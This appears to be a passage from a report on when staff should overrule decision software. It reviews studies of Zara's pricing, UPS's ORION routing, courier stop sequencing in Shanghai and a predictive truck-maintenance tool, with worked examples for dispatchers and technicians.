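The fashion retailer Zara introduced software that recommended price cuts for its clearance sales. The software raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the full launch in 2010, managers ignored its recommendations too often. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) traced this to the managers' older method, which focused on how soon the stock would run out, whereas the software was designed to maximize revenue. In countries where Zara owned its stores, each additional week the stock was expected to last was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would depart from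 the recommended price.

Zara then added the revenue measure that the software used to managers' screens, but this made no significant difference to adherence. When it also added a reference point that showed whether a figure was good or bad, adherence in countries with franchised stores rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the two changes together also helped increase revenue.

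Fleet staff may have similar habits. A dispatcher who has spent years avoiding empty miles could reject a plan that sends one truck out empty, even if it is the cheapest plan for the fleet. Showing the dispatcher the total cost of that plan and of the one they prefer might persuade them, and might also reveal a cost that the software missed.

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, examined whether people who override predictions are serving some other goal. An American city's inspection department gave its restaurant inspectors lists of places to visit, drawn partly from the inspectors' own rankings and partly from two algorithms. The simpler algorithm used only each restaurant's average number of past violations. The algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than the inspectors' choices, and the simpler one did nearly as well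 as the more complex one.

The inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one that they had ranked highly themselves. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that overriding the algorithm saved travel time, reduced overdue inspections, or led inspectors to more serious violations or more popular restaurants, any of which could have made it reasonable. Their paper is a preliminary draft about one department, and the inspectors may have had goals that nobody measured.

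Some exploratory evidence suggests that the inspectors turned down recommended restaurants that did not match their own ideas of a dirty restaurant. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the department had not told them that algorithms produced the recommendations. For a carrier, calling the software an "assistant" or hiding its role may not change much if people reject its recommendations because they disagree about which trucks tend to break down.

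Some advice works only if people change other things as well. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, by Lee and Sinchaisri, examines an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people online ran a virtual restaurant kitchen. After the chef left, some received an algorithm's tip to have the server, a slow cook, prepare two of the four burgers. The advice was good, since 19% of those who got it reached the best possible result by the last round, compared with under 1% of everyone else. But only 24% to 48% followed it, depending on the round, while 83% to 88% followed a more obvious tip from earlier players.

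Many players said using a slow cook made no sense. Others tried it, got a worse result and gave it up. One player took 41 steps to fill the orders in the round where they followed the tip, and 38 in each later round. The best possible was 34. That player had probably changed who cooked without rearranging the rest of the work.

Load assignment can have the same difficulty. If Truck 12 takes a poor load for the good of the fleet, the fleet loses the benefit when a second truck's dispatcher ignores their half of the plan. After one such day, both dispatchers would have evidence that the software's advice doesn't work. A fair trial has to cover the whole plan and last long enough for people to learn how to carry it out.

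### When explanations help and when they backfire

Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a case where people trusted software less when they could see how it worked. At Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, staff decided which products to send to which stores. For half of their decisions, they received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that also used older sales, promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

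Staff accepted the model's recommendations more often than the formula's. When the formula gave a surprising result, they invented an explanation for what had gone wrong inside it and overruled it. Where the two methods performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

The two methods differed in more than how easy they were to understand. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this, combined with the difficulty of arguing with the model, raised acceptance. Brown gives no figures for the difference in acceptance. The finding doesn't justify keeping carriers' software obscure, since staff who can't question a model will also accept its errors.

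Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong got a better result, reducing prediction error by about a quarter, when they showed people which inputs the algorithm had used without explaining its calculations. The difference between the two studies makes sense if people search an explanation for reasons to disagree. A formula contains many details they can object to, most of them irrelevant, whereas a dispatcher can use a list of inputs to check whether the software already had information about the blocked dock.

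### Workload, time pressure and experience

A heavy workload can make people more likely to reject good advice or to follow bad advice. At Zara, each additional price that managers responsible for company-owned stores had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase in the probability that they would depart from the recommendations. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency in the other direction, apparently leaving more of the work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca link the first pattern to the old method, in which managers merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make.

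A manager cannot assume that a busy dispatcher will accept every recommendation. Under pressure, people probably choose whichever option takes less effort. A rushed dispatcher will tend to approve a plan if that takes one click, but may go back to yesterday's route if the new plan is complicated and has to be entered by hand.

There is less evidence on time pressure. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so students had to react quickly. Everyone had the same ten seconds, so the results can't show whether more time would have led to better checking. Dispatchers have minutes for some decisions and technicians may have hours, which should at least make checking possible.

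Experience does not reliably stop people from rejecting good advice. Logg and colleagues asked 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals made forecasts for their jobs more often than the public did, but they gave less weight to advice of any kind. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they ignored so much of it. The test covered only a few events, however, and two of them were hard to predict.

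Experienced people also follow bad advice. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots flying in two-person crews still showed automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The pilots also tended to remember seeing signals that had never appeared. A technician who says after a breakdown that the coolant gauge looked normal may sincerely misremember it, so the recorded reading is better evidence.

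### Do people and software do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and programs catch each other's mistakes. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small.

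Results varied widely around this average. Combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when people were the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also worsened results in tasks that involved making a decision, but did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Choosing a route or a repair is a decision, so it belongs to the less promising group.

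This doesn't mean that the better party should always work alone. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before most current AI systems, and many gave people little or no information that the model lacked. Such information helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and a driver who can smell coolant likewise has an advantage over a student who sees the same numbers as the model.

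The pooled results show that a carrier can easily make the wrong comparison. Suppose late deliveries fall from 10% to 7% after dispatchers start using a routing program. Managers may credit the dispatchers and the program working together, but if the program's unaltered plans would have cut the figure to 5%, the dispatchers' changes are adding two late deliveries per hundred.

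## Do dispatchers and drivers improve on the plans they are given?

Studies of load assignment and delivery routes mostly favour the software's plans over people's changes, but they tend to measure miles or minutes and leave out much of what drivers know. To find out whether its own dispatchers' changes help, a carrier must record both what the software proposed and what people did. Few fleets have published such a comparison.

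### Matching drivers with loads

Powell, Marar and colleagues (2002), in *Implementing real-time optimization models*, studied software that recommended which driver should take which load at a truckload carrier, a company that hires out whole trailers. They compared six months of actual decisions with the software's recommendations, the first such comparison that they knew of. Dispatchers used the software a good deal, and the researchers call the project moderately successful, but they found that the carrier could have gained significantly more if dispatchers had used it more.

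Yet Powell and colleagues' biggest difficulty was that the software lacked information. People could question the computer's data and add what they knew. So some refusals were probably sound, even though dispatchers seem to have refused too often overall. A comparison like this can also overstate the loss. Suppose a dispatcher gives a driver a load that costs $80 more because it gets him home for his daughter's birthday. The records will show the $80, but not the chance that he would otherwise have quit.

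*Benefits & Challenges of Dispatch Automation*, an article by the software vendor Optimal Dynamics, gives examples of what load assignment software misses. A driver may dislike going into the Northeast in winter, or need to reach Florida to sell a boat, and mention it only in a phone call or a text. Warehouses differ in how long they keep trucks waiting. If a shipper says that mornings are easier, the preference may be entered as a strict pickup window from 8 to noon. The software will then rule out a truck that could arrive at 12:20, although the shipper would have accepted it. The company, which names Powell as a co-founder (Optimal Dynamics, 2022), sells automated dispatch, so it has little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

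Staff can put some of this information into the system. *Combining cost-based and rule-based knowledge in complex resource allocation problems* points out that some data are impossible or too expensive to collect, so even an optimal solution may solve the wrong problem. But experts often know roughly what a good solution looks like, such as which locomotives should pull which trains, and can express this as simple patterns. A dispatcher who keeps overriding the software for the same reason may have found such a pattern.

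Company results give little evidence of whether the software or its users produced the gains. *Dispatch Optimization in Bulk Tanker Transport Operations* (2020) reports savings of over $4 million a year at Schneider National, a large American carrier, from a new matching algorithm and new procedures that helped planners use its recommendations. This figure combines the effects of the software, the procedures and the planners' own decisions. Optimal Dynamics' *BCB Whitepaper* reports that one customer reached 100% adoption of its recommendations for load assignment and dispatching. Without overrides, that carrier can no longer learn from its own records whether its dispatchers would have done better.

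### When people follow only part of a plan

When one dispatcher ignores their half of a plan, the fleet as a whole can drive many more empty miles. Suppose Truck 12 is 10 miles from a load of paper and 30 miles from a load of tinned food, while Truck 7 is 20 miles from the paper and 90 miles from the food. The best plan sends Truck 12 to the food and Truck 7 to the paper, for a total of 50 empty miles. If Truck 12's dispatcher sends it to the nearer load instead, Truck 7 has to drive 90 miles to the food, and the total rises to 100.

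Suppose Truck 7's dispatcher ignores the plan and sends the truck home. A spare truck, 80 miles from either load, then has to collect the load that Truck 12 doesn't take. The table shows the empty miles driven to reach the two loads.

| | Truck 7 takes its load | Truck 7 goes home |
|---|---|---|
| **Best plan for both trucks** | 30 + 20 = 50 miles | 30 + 80 = 110 miles |
| **Truck 12 takes its nearest load** | 10 + 90 = 100 miles | 10 + 80 = 90 miles |

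If Truck 7 goes home half the time, the best plan averages 80 miles and the simpler method 95, so its advantage shrinks from 50 miles to 15. If the truck goes home more than about 71% of the time, the simpler method is better.

*On the Value of Optimal Myopic Solutions* (Powell, Towns and Marar, 2000) simulates dispatching when customer orders and travel times are uncertain and users do not adopt all the recommendations. Dispatch software usually finds the best assignments given current information and recalculates when something changes. The paper calls such solutions "myopic" because they ignore what may happen later. It compares them with various "greedy" methods, which take the best immediate option with less regard for the total.

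In a simulation, the optimal solutions were only slightly better than the greedy ones when uncertainty was relatively high, and one deliberately suboptimal method beat the optimal solutions under a wide range of conditions. The simulation tested planning methods rather than human judgement, so it doesn't show that dispatchers choose well when they depart from a plan. But it does mean a carrier can't assume it will get 80% of the promised saving if its dispatchers follow 80% of the plan.

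Partial adoption also makes overrides hard to judge. Truck 7's dispatcher may have had a good reason to send the truck home, but the extra miles will appear under the spare truck. The carrier would have to add up the miles for all three trucks to see how the decision affected total mileage.

### Why the nearest stop can be the wrong one

Choosing a sequence of stops is a version of the travelling salesman problem. The task is to find the order that visits each place once in the least total time, given the travel time between every two places. In the classic version the traveller returns to the start, but a courier's route can also end at the last customer.

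People can often find a good order for a few stops by looking at a map. This gets harder with more stops, because going to one place first changes the distance to all the others. A tempting shortcut is to always go to the nearest remaining stop.

A van on a straight road might have three deliveries to make, 2 minutes east, 3 minutes west and 9 minutes east of its starting point. If the driver always picks the nearest stop, the van goes 2 minutes east, 5 minutes back west and then 12 minutes east, which takes 19 minutes in total. Going west first takes 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 minutes. The faster route starts with a stop that isn't the nearest, so a driver who judges the plan by its first step may think it is wrong.

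Real delivery routes have rules besides customers' delivery hours. A van may have to return to a business in the afternoon to collect outgoing parcels, for example. Planning a route also means deciding how much risk of lateness to accept and whether saving a few minutes is worth an awkward order of packages in the van. Drivers may make these decisions better than the software does.

### How UPS changed its routes

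*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the parcel company UPS developed ORION, the routing software for its 55,000 American drivers. A typical driver made 140 to 160 stops a day. The authors worked for UPS, but they are unusually open about the failure of the first version.

Before ORION, UPS engineers gave each area a "base route", a continuous path along its streets that drivers were expected to follow roughly. Many of those streets had no deliveries on a given day, so UPS taught drivers to adjust the route themselves. The first version of ORION dropped the base route and looked for a low-cost sequence of stops that met the time limits. UPS staff tested its routes by driving them in a car and pretending to serve each customer. After several months they concluded that delivery drivers couldn't use the routes, and management gave the team 12 months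 to prove the idea or shut the project down.

Before putting its routing software into regular use, UPS tested it and found several good reasons for drivers to depart from its plans. The routes changed too much from day to day for drivers to rely on habits such as avoiding a school when the children came out. The software ignored how staff had loaded the van, so drivers had to hunt for packages. It put some business deliveries late in the day, when drivers should already have been collecting parcels from those businesses. Customers were not always where the map showed them.

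The team then spent months building routes by hand, because UPS had few written rules about what made a route good. They decided to bring back the base route as part of the calculation. In simplified form, the second version looked for the lowest value of:

travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for leaving a customer's usual position in the route

Suppose a customer is normally served between third and tenth on the route. Serving that customer fourteenth would be four places too late. If the penalty were $1 per place (an invented figure), ORION would make the change only if doing so saved more than $4 elsewhere. A planner can change the limits, for example at Christmas, when a heavily loaded van may need to stay close to the base route. The team also increased the penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both raise the risk of an accident.

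UPS also had to correct its maps. Preparing one driver's route for ORION initially took an estimated 17 working days, much of it spent on map corrections, which made the project hard to justify. New tools that used GPS records from vans and handheld computers cut this to six days. If a carrier buys routing software without correcting its maps, its drivers may have good reasons to ignore the routes it produces.

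Holland and colleagues report that ORION's adjustments to the base route were better on average than the drivers' own. In one example, a driver went to two neighbourhoods twice, while ORION's route went to each once. That change and a more efficient path through a third area saved 30 miles.

UPS's ORION project cost $295 million, and the company estimated that it had saved $320 million by December 2015. At full deployment, UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles a year. With 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, the mileage saving is about seven miles per driver per day. An internal unit with no stake in the project verified the savings, but nobody outside UPS appears to have done so. Some of the gains came from planners, who used what they learned from ORION to improve the base routes and divide the work more accurately among vans.

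Holland and colleagues report how many UPS drivers used ORION, which rose from 21 in 2008 to an expected 55,000 in 2016, but not what share of its sequences those drivers followed. UPS required each delivery centre to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. This measured the centre's overall results, including the effects of any overrides.

According to the UPS account, some drivers could also do better than ORION, either because its data had flaws or because people could make judgements that it couldn't. A small share of drivers and managers still disliked ORION. The account therefore supports using the software as the starting point, but it doesn't show what happened when drivers overrode it.

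### Soft-drink deliveries in Mexico and the United States

Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, studied a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company, using records of both the planned and the actual sequence of stops. They measured the effect of the sequence by adding up the straight-line distances between stops, so that a driver's choice of streets wouldn't affect the result.

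| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Routes studied** | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| **Average stops per route** | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| **Routes that departed from the planned sequence** | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| **Added straight-line distance on those routes** | 12.1% | 1.7% |

The American crews changed the plan far more often than the Mexican crews, but their changes added much less distance. Averaged over all routes, including those with no deviation, distance rose by roughly 1.4% in the United States and 5.5% in Mexico, so a manager who looked only at adherence would have misjudged which country had the larger problem.

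Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value. This conclusion is reasonable for the Mexican figures but less certain for the American ones. An average American route was about 107 kilometres long, so if road distance rose in the same proportion, a crew that deviated from the plan drove less than two extra kilometres. Finding a free loading bay or avoiding a queue at a store could easily save more time than the extra driving took. The summary of their results covers sequence and distance, but not whether the changes saved time at the stops.

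The reported deviation rates may also be somewhat too high. Li and Phillips removed the records of distribution centres and months that showed no deviations, because they thought these were probably inaccurate. If some crews really had followed every plan, removing their records would raise the measured share of routes that deviated.

Crews deviated more often on routes with more customers or more postal areas, and added proportionally more distance there. The researchers suggest that the company focus on these routes. This makes sense whether the crews or the plans are at fault, because a longer list of stops is harder to put in order by eye and also makes it more likely that the planning software will have a customer's details wrong.

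Postal codes were among the best predictors of whether a crew would deviate. This suggests that some of the reasons were local, such as poor street access or a depot's habit of ignoring plans, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The prediction models' accuracy is less impressive when compared with simple guessing. In the United States the accuracy was 84%, while always guessing that a crew would deviate would be right about 80% of the time. In Mexico it was 71%, compared with about 54% for always guessing that a crew would follow the plan.

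### Couriers in Shanghai

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) examined how couriers choose their next stop. The study started with records from the Chinese logistics company Cainiao of about 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai over six months. The final analysis covers 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops, because the exact best order for longer routes took too long to calculate.

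These records contained no recommended routes, so the researchers calculated the benchmark themselves. They don't know what navigation tools the couriers had or what guidance the couriers saw. They trained a program to predict travel speed between any two stops from the locations, the hour and the day of the week, and used the resulting travel times to find the fastest order for the remaining stops. Each time a courier chose a different next stop, they recalculated the order from that stop.

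Couriers chose the same next stop as the researchers' benchmark solution 47% of the time. The match rate was 65% with two packages left, when chance alone would give 50%, and below 30% with 14 or more. These figures aren't adherence rates, because a courier who departed from the benchmark may have been following the company's software exactly.

The researchers then estimated how much different features of a stop affected its chance of being next. Distance mattered most, even more than predicted travel time. When everything else was equal, a stop was about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen if it was next on the benchmark route. But if it was farther away than another stop, in both distance and time, this advantage shrank:

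relative chance = 1.65 / (1 + extra distance)^1.58

If the benchmark stop is 37% farther away than the other stop (an extra distance of 0.37), the result is about 1, so the courier is equally likely to choose either. If it is twice as far away (an extra distance of 1), the result is about 0.55, so the courier will probably choose the nearer stop. Couriers also preferred stops on the outer edge of the remaining area, perhaps because this left a smaller area to cover.

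To estimate how these choices affected travel time, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul divided the predicted time of the courier's actual sequence by the predicted time of the benchmark route. The median ratio was 1.54, so the typical route had 54% more predicted travel time than the benchmark. Only about 6% of routes were at least as fast as the benchmark. The average increase was higher, at 91%, because a few routes were much longer.

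Part of the 54% may come from the benchmark rather than the couriers. At the median, the couriers' routes took 51% longer than the program predicted for them. For example, if the program predicted 60 minutes for the fastest order of a set of deliveries, it might predict 92 minutes for the courier's order, which would actually take 139. When predictions are uncertain, an optimiser also tends to pick trips whose times have been underestimated, because those look fastest. Nobody drove the benchmark routes, so their real times are unknown.

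Couriers do not seem to have departed from the benchmark mainly to avoid traffic that the program couldn't see. If they had, the routes that departed furthest from the benchmark should have gone better than predicted, but the study found no correlation between the size of the departure and performance relative to the prediction. Couriers may still have been responding to promised delivery times or other customer needs, which the study couldn't rule out because its records had no information about customers or packages.

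Experience made little difference to the typical sequence. The median increase in predicted time over the benchmark was 54% for couriers with more than 11 previous working days and 55% for newer couriers. But experienced couriers' worst routes were much better. The worst 1% of their routes had predicted times at least 4.4 times the benchmark's, compared with at least 8.6 times for newer couriers. Experienced couriers also came closer to the predicted times for the sequences they chose, so they had probably learned to make each delivery faster.

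The case against the couriers is strongest on long routes. In the longer half of the sample, the median increase was 80%, and fewer than one in 500 of the couriers' sequences matched or beat the benchmark. In the shorter half, the median increase was 29%, and about one in nine matched or beat it. Even if the benchmark is too optimistic, a preference for near stops, the same mistake as in the example with three stops on a straight road, would explain why the gap grows with the number of choices.

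### What drivers know

Researchers who try to build routes that drivers will use describe deviations more favourably. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) notes that drivers consider congestion, parking and the location of fuel stations, which the planning software's objective leaves out. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention drivers who avoid school streets in the morning or visit offices when someone will be there to accept the package. They also cite a study by Mao and colleagues in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge had shorter delivery times.

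These benefits are plausible, but the studies that mention them often use them to justify the research and don't measure how much time they save. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) says only that an experienced driver's route may be preferable in practice. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that drivers who change the route may also increase fuel consumption or delivery time, or disrupt the order in which staff packed the van.

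In *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), an Amazon driver's route had a travel time of 177 minutes, the fastest route took 172, and a third route similar to the driver's took 174.5. The driver's route was five minutes, or about 3%, slower than the fastest, but it was still the better route if it saved two minutes of looking for parking at each of three stops. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a driver may need only a little local knowledge to justify a small detour.

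### Learning routes from drivers

Amazon treated drivers' deviations as information about what its routes lacked. For the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which it ran with MIT, it gave researchers past routes and the order in which experienced drivers had made the stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), each route had 50 to 250 stops. Participants had to predict the order an experienced driver would choose for a new set of deliveries.

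One method is inverse optimisation. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) starts with the routes that expert drivers chose and works backwards to the trip costs that would explain them, whereas normal route planning starts with the cost of each trip between stops and finds the best order. If a driver regularly makes a six-minute trip when a four-minute one is available, the program can raise the cost it assigns to the shorter trip until the driver's choice looks sensible. This can account for a problem such as a lack of parking at the end of the shorter trip without anyone entering it into the program.

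Other methods use the way drivers divide up their work. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) assumes that a driver finishes all the stops in one zone before moving to the next. It learns the order of the zones from past routes, an order that may reflect conditions on the ground, ease of navigation or preference. An optimiser can then order the stops within each zone. This division makes sense if drivers know which part of town to visit first but have no special insight into how to order 15 houses on neighbouring streets.

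The German parcel company DHL also tries to include drivers' knowledge. As Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe it, the method of Arıkan and colleagues uses courier behaviour to identify which moves between stops are impossible, and the software then plans routes that avoid them. For example, if couriers never go straight from one street to the next because a fence separates them, the software can rule out that move and still choose the best route without it.

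These methods can also copy drivers' mistakes. A program trained only to imitate the Shanghai couriers would probably learn to go to the nearest stop first. It would then score high on any test that rewards similarity to real routes, while teaching new couriers the same inefficient habits. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* criticises the Amazon challenge for not asking participants to minimise the total cost of a route. Its own approach considers both travel time and similarity to drivers' routes, so a planner can see how much extra time a route that drivers prefer would take.

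Amazon took its example routes from experienced drivers, but the Shanghai results suggest that experience alone doesn't guarantee a good sequence. A carrier would do better to learn from routes that finished early, with few failed deliveries and no missed deadlines, after allowing for the difficulty of each day's work.

### Telling a better plan from a shortcut

When different drivers make the same change at the same place and the records show a benefit, the change is probably an improvement on the plan. Suppose the software schedules a bakery delivery for eight, but four drivers have put it off until half past nine. Trucks that arrive at eight wait 25 minutes for the dock, while those that arrive later wait five. Even if the change adds eight minutes of driving, it saves 12 minutes overall. The carrier should correct the bakery's delivery hours in the software so that new drivers don't have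 to rediscover the problem.

A shortcut leaves a different pattern in the records: the driver tends to choose the nearest stop each time and leave the distant ones for the end, whichever customers they are. The first hour goes well because the van makes many quick deliveries, but the whole route takes longer. This is most likely on days with many stops. A carrier therefore has to compare total time from the first departure to the last delivery, including waiting, parking and any second visits, because comparing only the first few stops would favour the shortcut.

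Drivers sometimes have a good reason to deviate from the plan but then choose a bad order for the remaining stops. A driver who knows that a road is closed may be right to skip the next stop, but then lose more time by working out the order of the other 30 alone. It is usually better to enter the closure into the software and let it calculate a new order. If the software can't do that during the day, the driver should make the smallest change that avoids the closed road and then return to the plan.

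## Do repair and parts decisions improve when people can overrule the software?

Technicians at a large American truck fleet made better repair decisions, by the best available estimate, once they had software predictions they were free to ignore. But merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profit, on average, when they overruled their software. These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. The truck study compared technicians with and without software. Only the retail experiment measured the effect of overruling the software, by comparing the merchants' changes with the software's own decisions.

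### An alert tool for truck engines

The truck study, by Harris and Yellen, looked at the company that delivers its own consumer goods. In March 2020 the company bought a tool, which the researchers call PredictFix, that alerts technicians when a truck's sensor readings and fault codes suggest a high risk of engine trouble. Managers, rather than the algorithm, sorted the types of alert into high and medium severity. They rated engine overheating as high but a coolant leak like Truck 12's as medium.

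Technicians could already see the underlying data, but there was too much of it to use. The median truck produced 136 fault codes a month, and technicians said a very large share were false alarms. The study's data contain 8.3 million fault codes but fewer than 3,000 alerts, so the tool mainly helped by picking out the patterns that mattered.

Harris and Yellen compared about six months before the tool arrived (September 2019 to March 2020) with 20 months that began a year after it arrived (March 2021 to November 2022). They tracked each truck week by week, which gave them 4,406 truck-weeks from before and 16,925 from after. They included only repairs that technicians chose to make and left out scheduled maintenance.

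### How technicians responded to alerts

Technicians would have responded to some of the same fault codes without an alert, so counting repairs in alert weeks would overstate the tool's influence. To account for this, Harris and Yellen trained a program to imitate PredictFix and used it to identify the weeks before March 2020 in which the tool would have sent a high-severity alert. In those weeks, the probability of a repair was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the week before. Once technicians were receiving alerts, the increase was 26.3 points.

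The difference of 18.0 points is the estimated effect of the alert itself. That is large compared with the 10.5% of all truck-weeks in which technicians repaired a truck's engine. The effect of a medium-severity alert was about five points.

Yet a repair took place in only 36.6% of the truck-weeks with a high-severity alert. Technicians may have overlooked or misunderstood many alerts. They may also have had good reasons to wait, because the tool did not account for what a repair would cost that week. Harris and Yellen show that even a perfect yes-or-no alert could not settle every case. An alert is reason enough to do a cheap repair, and the lack of one is reason enough to put off an expensive repair. But a technician who gets an alert about an expensive repair, or no alert about a cheap one, needs to know more about the risk.

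### Why breakdowns did not fall

If technicians had a good predictor and responded to it, the fleet should have had fewer breakdowns, fewer repairs or both, but there was no clear drop in either. Engines broke down in about 1.4% of truck-weeks before the tool and 1.7% after, while the repair rate fell from 10.8% to 10.5%. Neither change was statistically significant. The breakdown figures are too imprecise to settle much, with a margin of error that runs from a slight fall to a rise of about half.

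Harris and Yellen attribute this to the pandemic, which made repairs more expensive just as the tool arrived. Parts and labour cost more, workshops had 12% more open work orders per truck, and some parts were probably unavailable. These conditions raise the threshold for a repair, which on its own would have meant fewer repairs and more breakdowns. The totals could therefore have hidden better decisions. This explanation is plausible, but the raw rates can't confirm it.

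### Separating beliefs from costs

When a technician leaves a truck running, the record doesn't show whether they thought the risk was low or the repair too expensive. Harris and Yellen separated these reasons by looking at how repairs varied with sensor readings and how busy the workshop was. If two trucks have similar readings but one is at a busier workshop, a difference in repairs reflects cost. A difference between trucks with different readings at equally busy workshops reflects what technicians believe about the risk.

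In its simplest form, their model is:

chance of repair = Λ(θ × (perceived risk − threshold))

The threshold is the repair rule's ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost. Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and gives 50% when the perceived risk equals the threshold. θ describes how sharply decisions change as the risk moves past the threshold. The change is gradual because costs vary in ways the data don't record, for example when a part is missing.

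Before the tool, the estimate of θ was 25.4 and the average threshold was 9.1%. With those values, a technician who thinks a truck has a 2% risk of breaking down will repair it about 14% of the time, and one who thinks the risk is 12% will repair it about 68% of the time. The average threshold rose to 11.5% in the later period, which is consistent with repairs having become more expensive.

### Better predictions and fewer repairs

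Harris and Yellen estimated what technicians believed, then checked those beliefs against the breakdowns that followed. They used the AUC, or "area under the curve". If one truck is picked at random from those that broke down in a given week and another from those that didn't, the AUC is the chance that the technicians' beliefs ranked the first as riskier. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

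Technicians ranked about 60 pairs in 100 correctly without the tool and about 70 with it (scores of 0.598 and 0.704). The researchers' prediction program, which used the same truck data, scored 0.779, so the tool closed about 59% of the gap between the technicians and the program.

Harris and Yellen estimated the savings by simulation, not from the company's accounts. They held repair costs at their earlier level and simulated 500,000 truck-years for each of three technicians: one with the beliefs about risk they had estimated for the period before the tool, one with the beliefs from after, and one who knew the true risk as their program calculated it. The technician with the tool spent $240 less per truck per year than the one without. Knowing the true risk would have saved another $43, so the tool achieved about 85% (240 / 283) of the saving possible from better decisions.

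The company's staff thought that a breakdown cost between $5,000 and $10,000. The published savings figures of $240 and $480 correspond to those two prices, so the range between them is not a margin of error.

All of the gain came from spending less on repairs. In the simulation, repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, that increase is roughly one more breakdown a year for every 83 trucks. A fleet of 700 trucks would save a net $168,000 or so a year but have around eight more breakdowns. Its drivers and customers would notice those breakdowns more readily than the reduction in repairs.

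The tool closed 85% of the cost gap but only 59% of the gap in ranking because the mistakes it prevented were the worst ones. Without the tool, the simulated technician made the wrong choice in 4.3% of truck-weeks, sometimes paying for an expensive repair on a truck that was in little danger. With the tool, the error rate was 1.5%, and most of the remaining mistakes were close calls that cost little.

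Fleets that judge predictive tools by the breakdowns they prevent could miss the savings from not repairing healthy trucks. Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance* reports that Knight-Swift, a large American carrier, uses such tools to prevent up to 15 tows a month. A figure like this depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the tools, and it leaves out any such savings.

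### When no alert appears

The company's managers bought PredictFix to find trucks at risk, but Harris and Yellen think it was even more useful for identifying trucks at low risk. Before the tool arrived, technicians overestimated the risk by ten percentage points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks. Afterwards, expensive repairs based on such overestimates almost stopped. The researchers infer that when no alert appeared, technicians felt able to leave alone a truck they would otherwise have repaired.

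This inference fits the results, but the study has no record of what technicians were thinking. They had also worked with the tool for a year by the time the later data begin, and may have learned which fault codes to worry about.

Even if the inference is right, the lack of an alert is weak evidence that a truck is safe. The table shows 10,000 hypothetical truck-weeks, assuming that 1.5% end in an engine breakdown (about the fleet's average) and that high-severity alerts appear as often as they did in the study.

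| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Share that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-severity alert** | 32 | 227 | 12.4% |
| **No high-severity alert** | 118 | 9,623 | 1.2% |

An alert raises the risk about eightfold, from 1.5% to 12.4%. The absence of one lowers it only from 1.5% to 1.2%, and 118 of the 150 breakdowns happen without a high-severity alert. (Medium-severity alerts would have preceded some of those, and repairs to flagged trucks keep the 12.4% down.)

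A missing alert can still help correct a technician who overreacts to data the tool has also processed. Suppose Truck 12 produces 40 fault codes in a day and a technician, alarmed by the number, puts the risk at 12%. If the tool processed the same codes without sending an alert, the technician has good reason to doubt that figure. But if the technician is worried because the cab smells of coolant, the missing alert is a much weaker reason to lower the estimate.

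A truck may also show no alert for several reasons. It may be healthy, or its risk may be just below the level that triggers an alert. The failing part may be one that the tool doesn't cover, such as a brake. Or the telematics unit may have lost power, which looks the same on the screen as a truck in perfect condition. Before relying on the absence of an alert, a technician should at least check when the truck last sent data.

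Accountability also affects how people respond when the software raises no alert. Harris and Yellen suggest that a technician who used to repair too much, for fear of being blamed for a breakdown, might repair less because the absence of an alert gives them "cover" against criticism. This saves money if the fear was excessive. But a technician who never looked at the truck gets the same cover, and the carrier may still be liable if a driver had already reported the defect.

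### How firm is the estimate?

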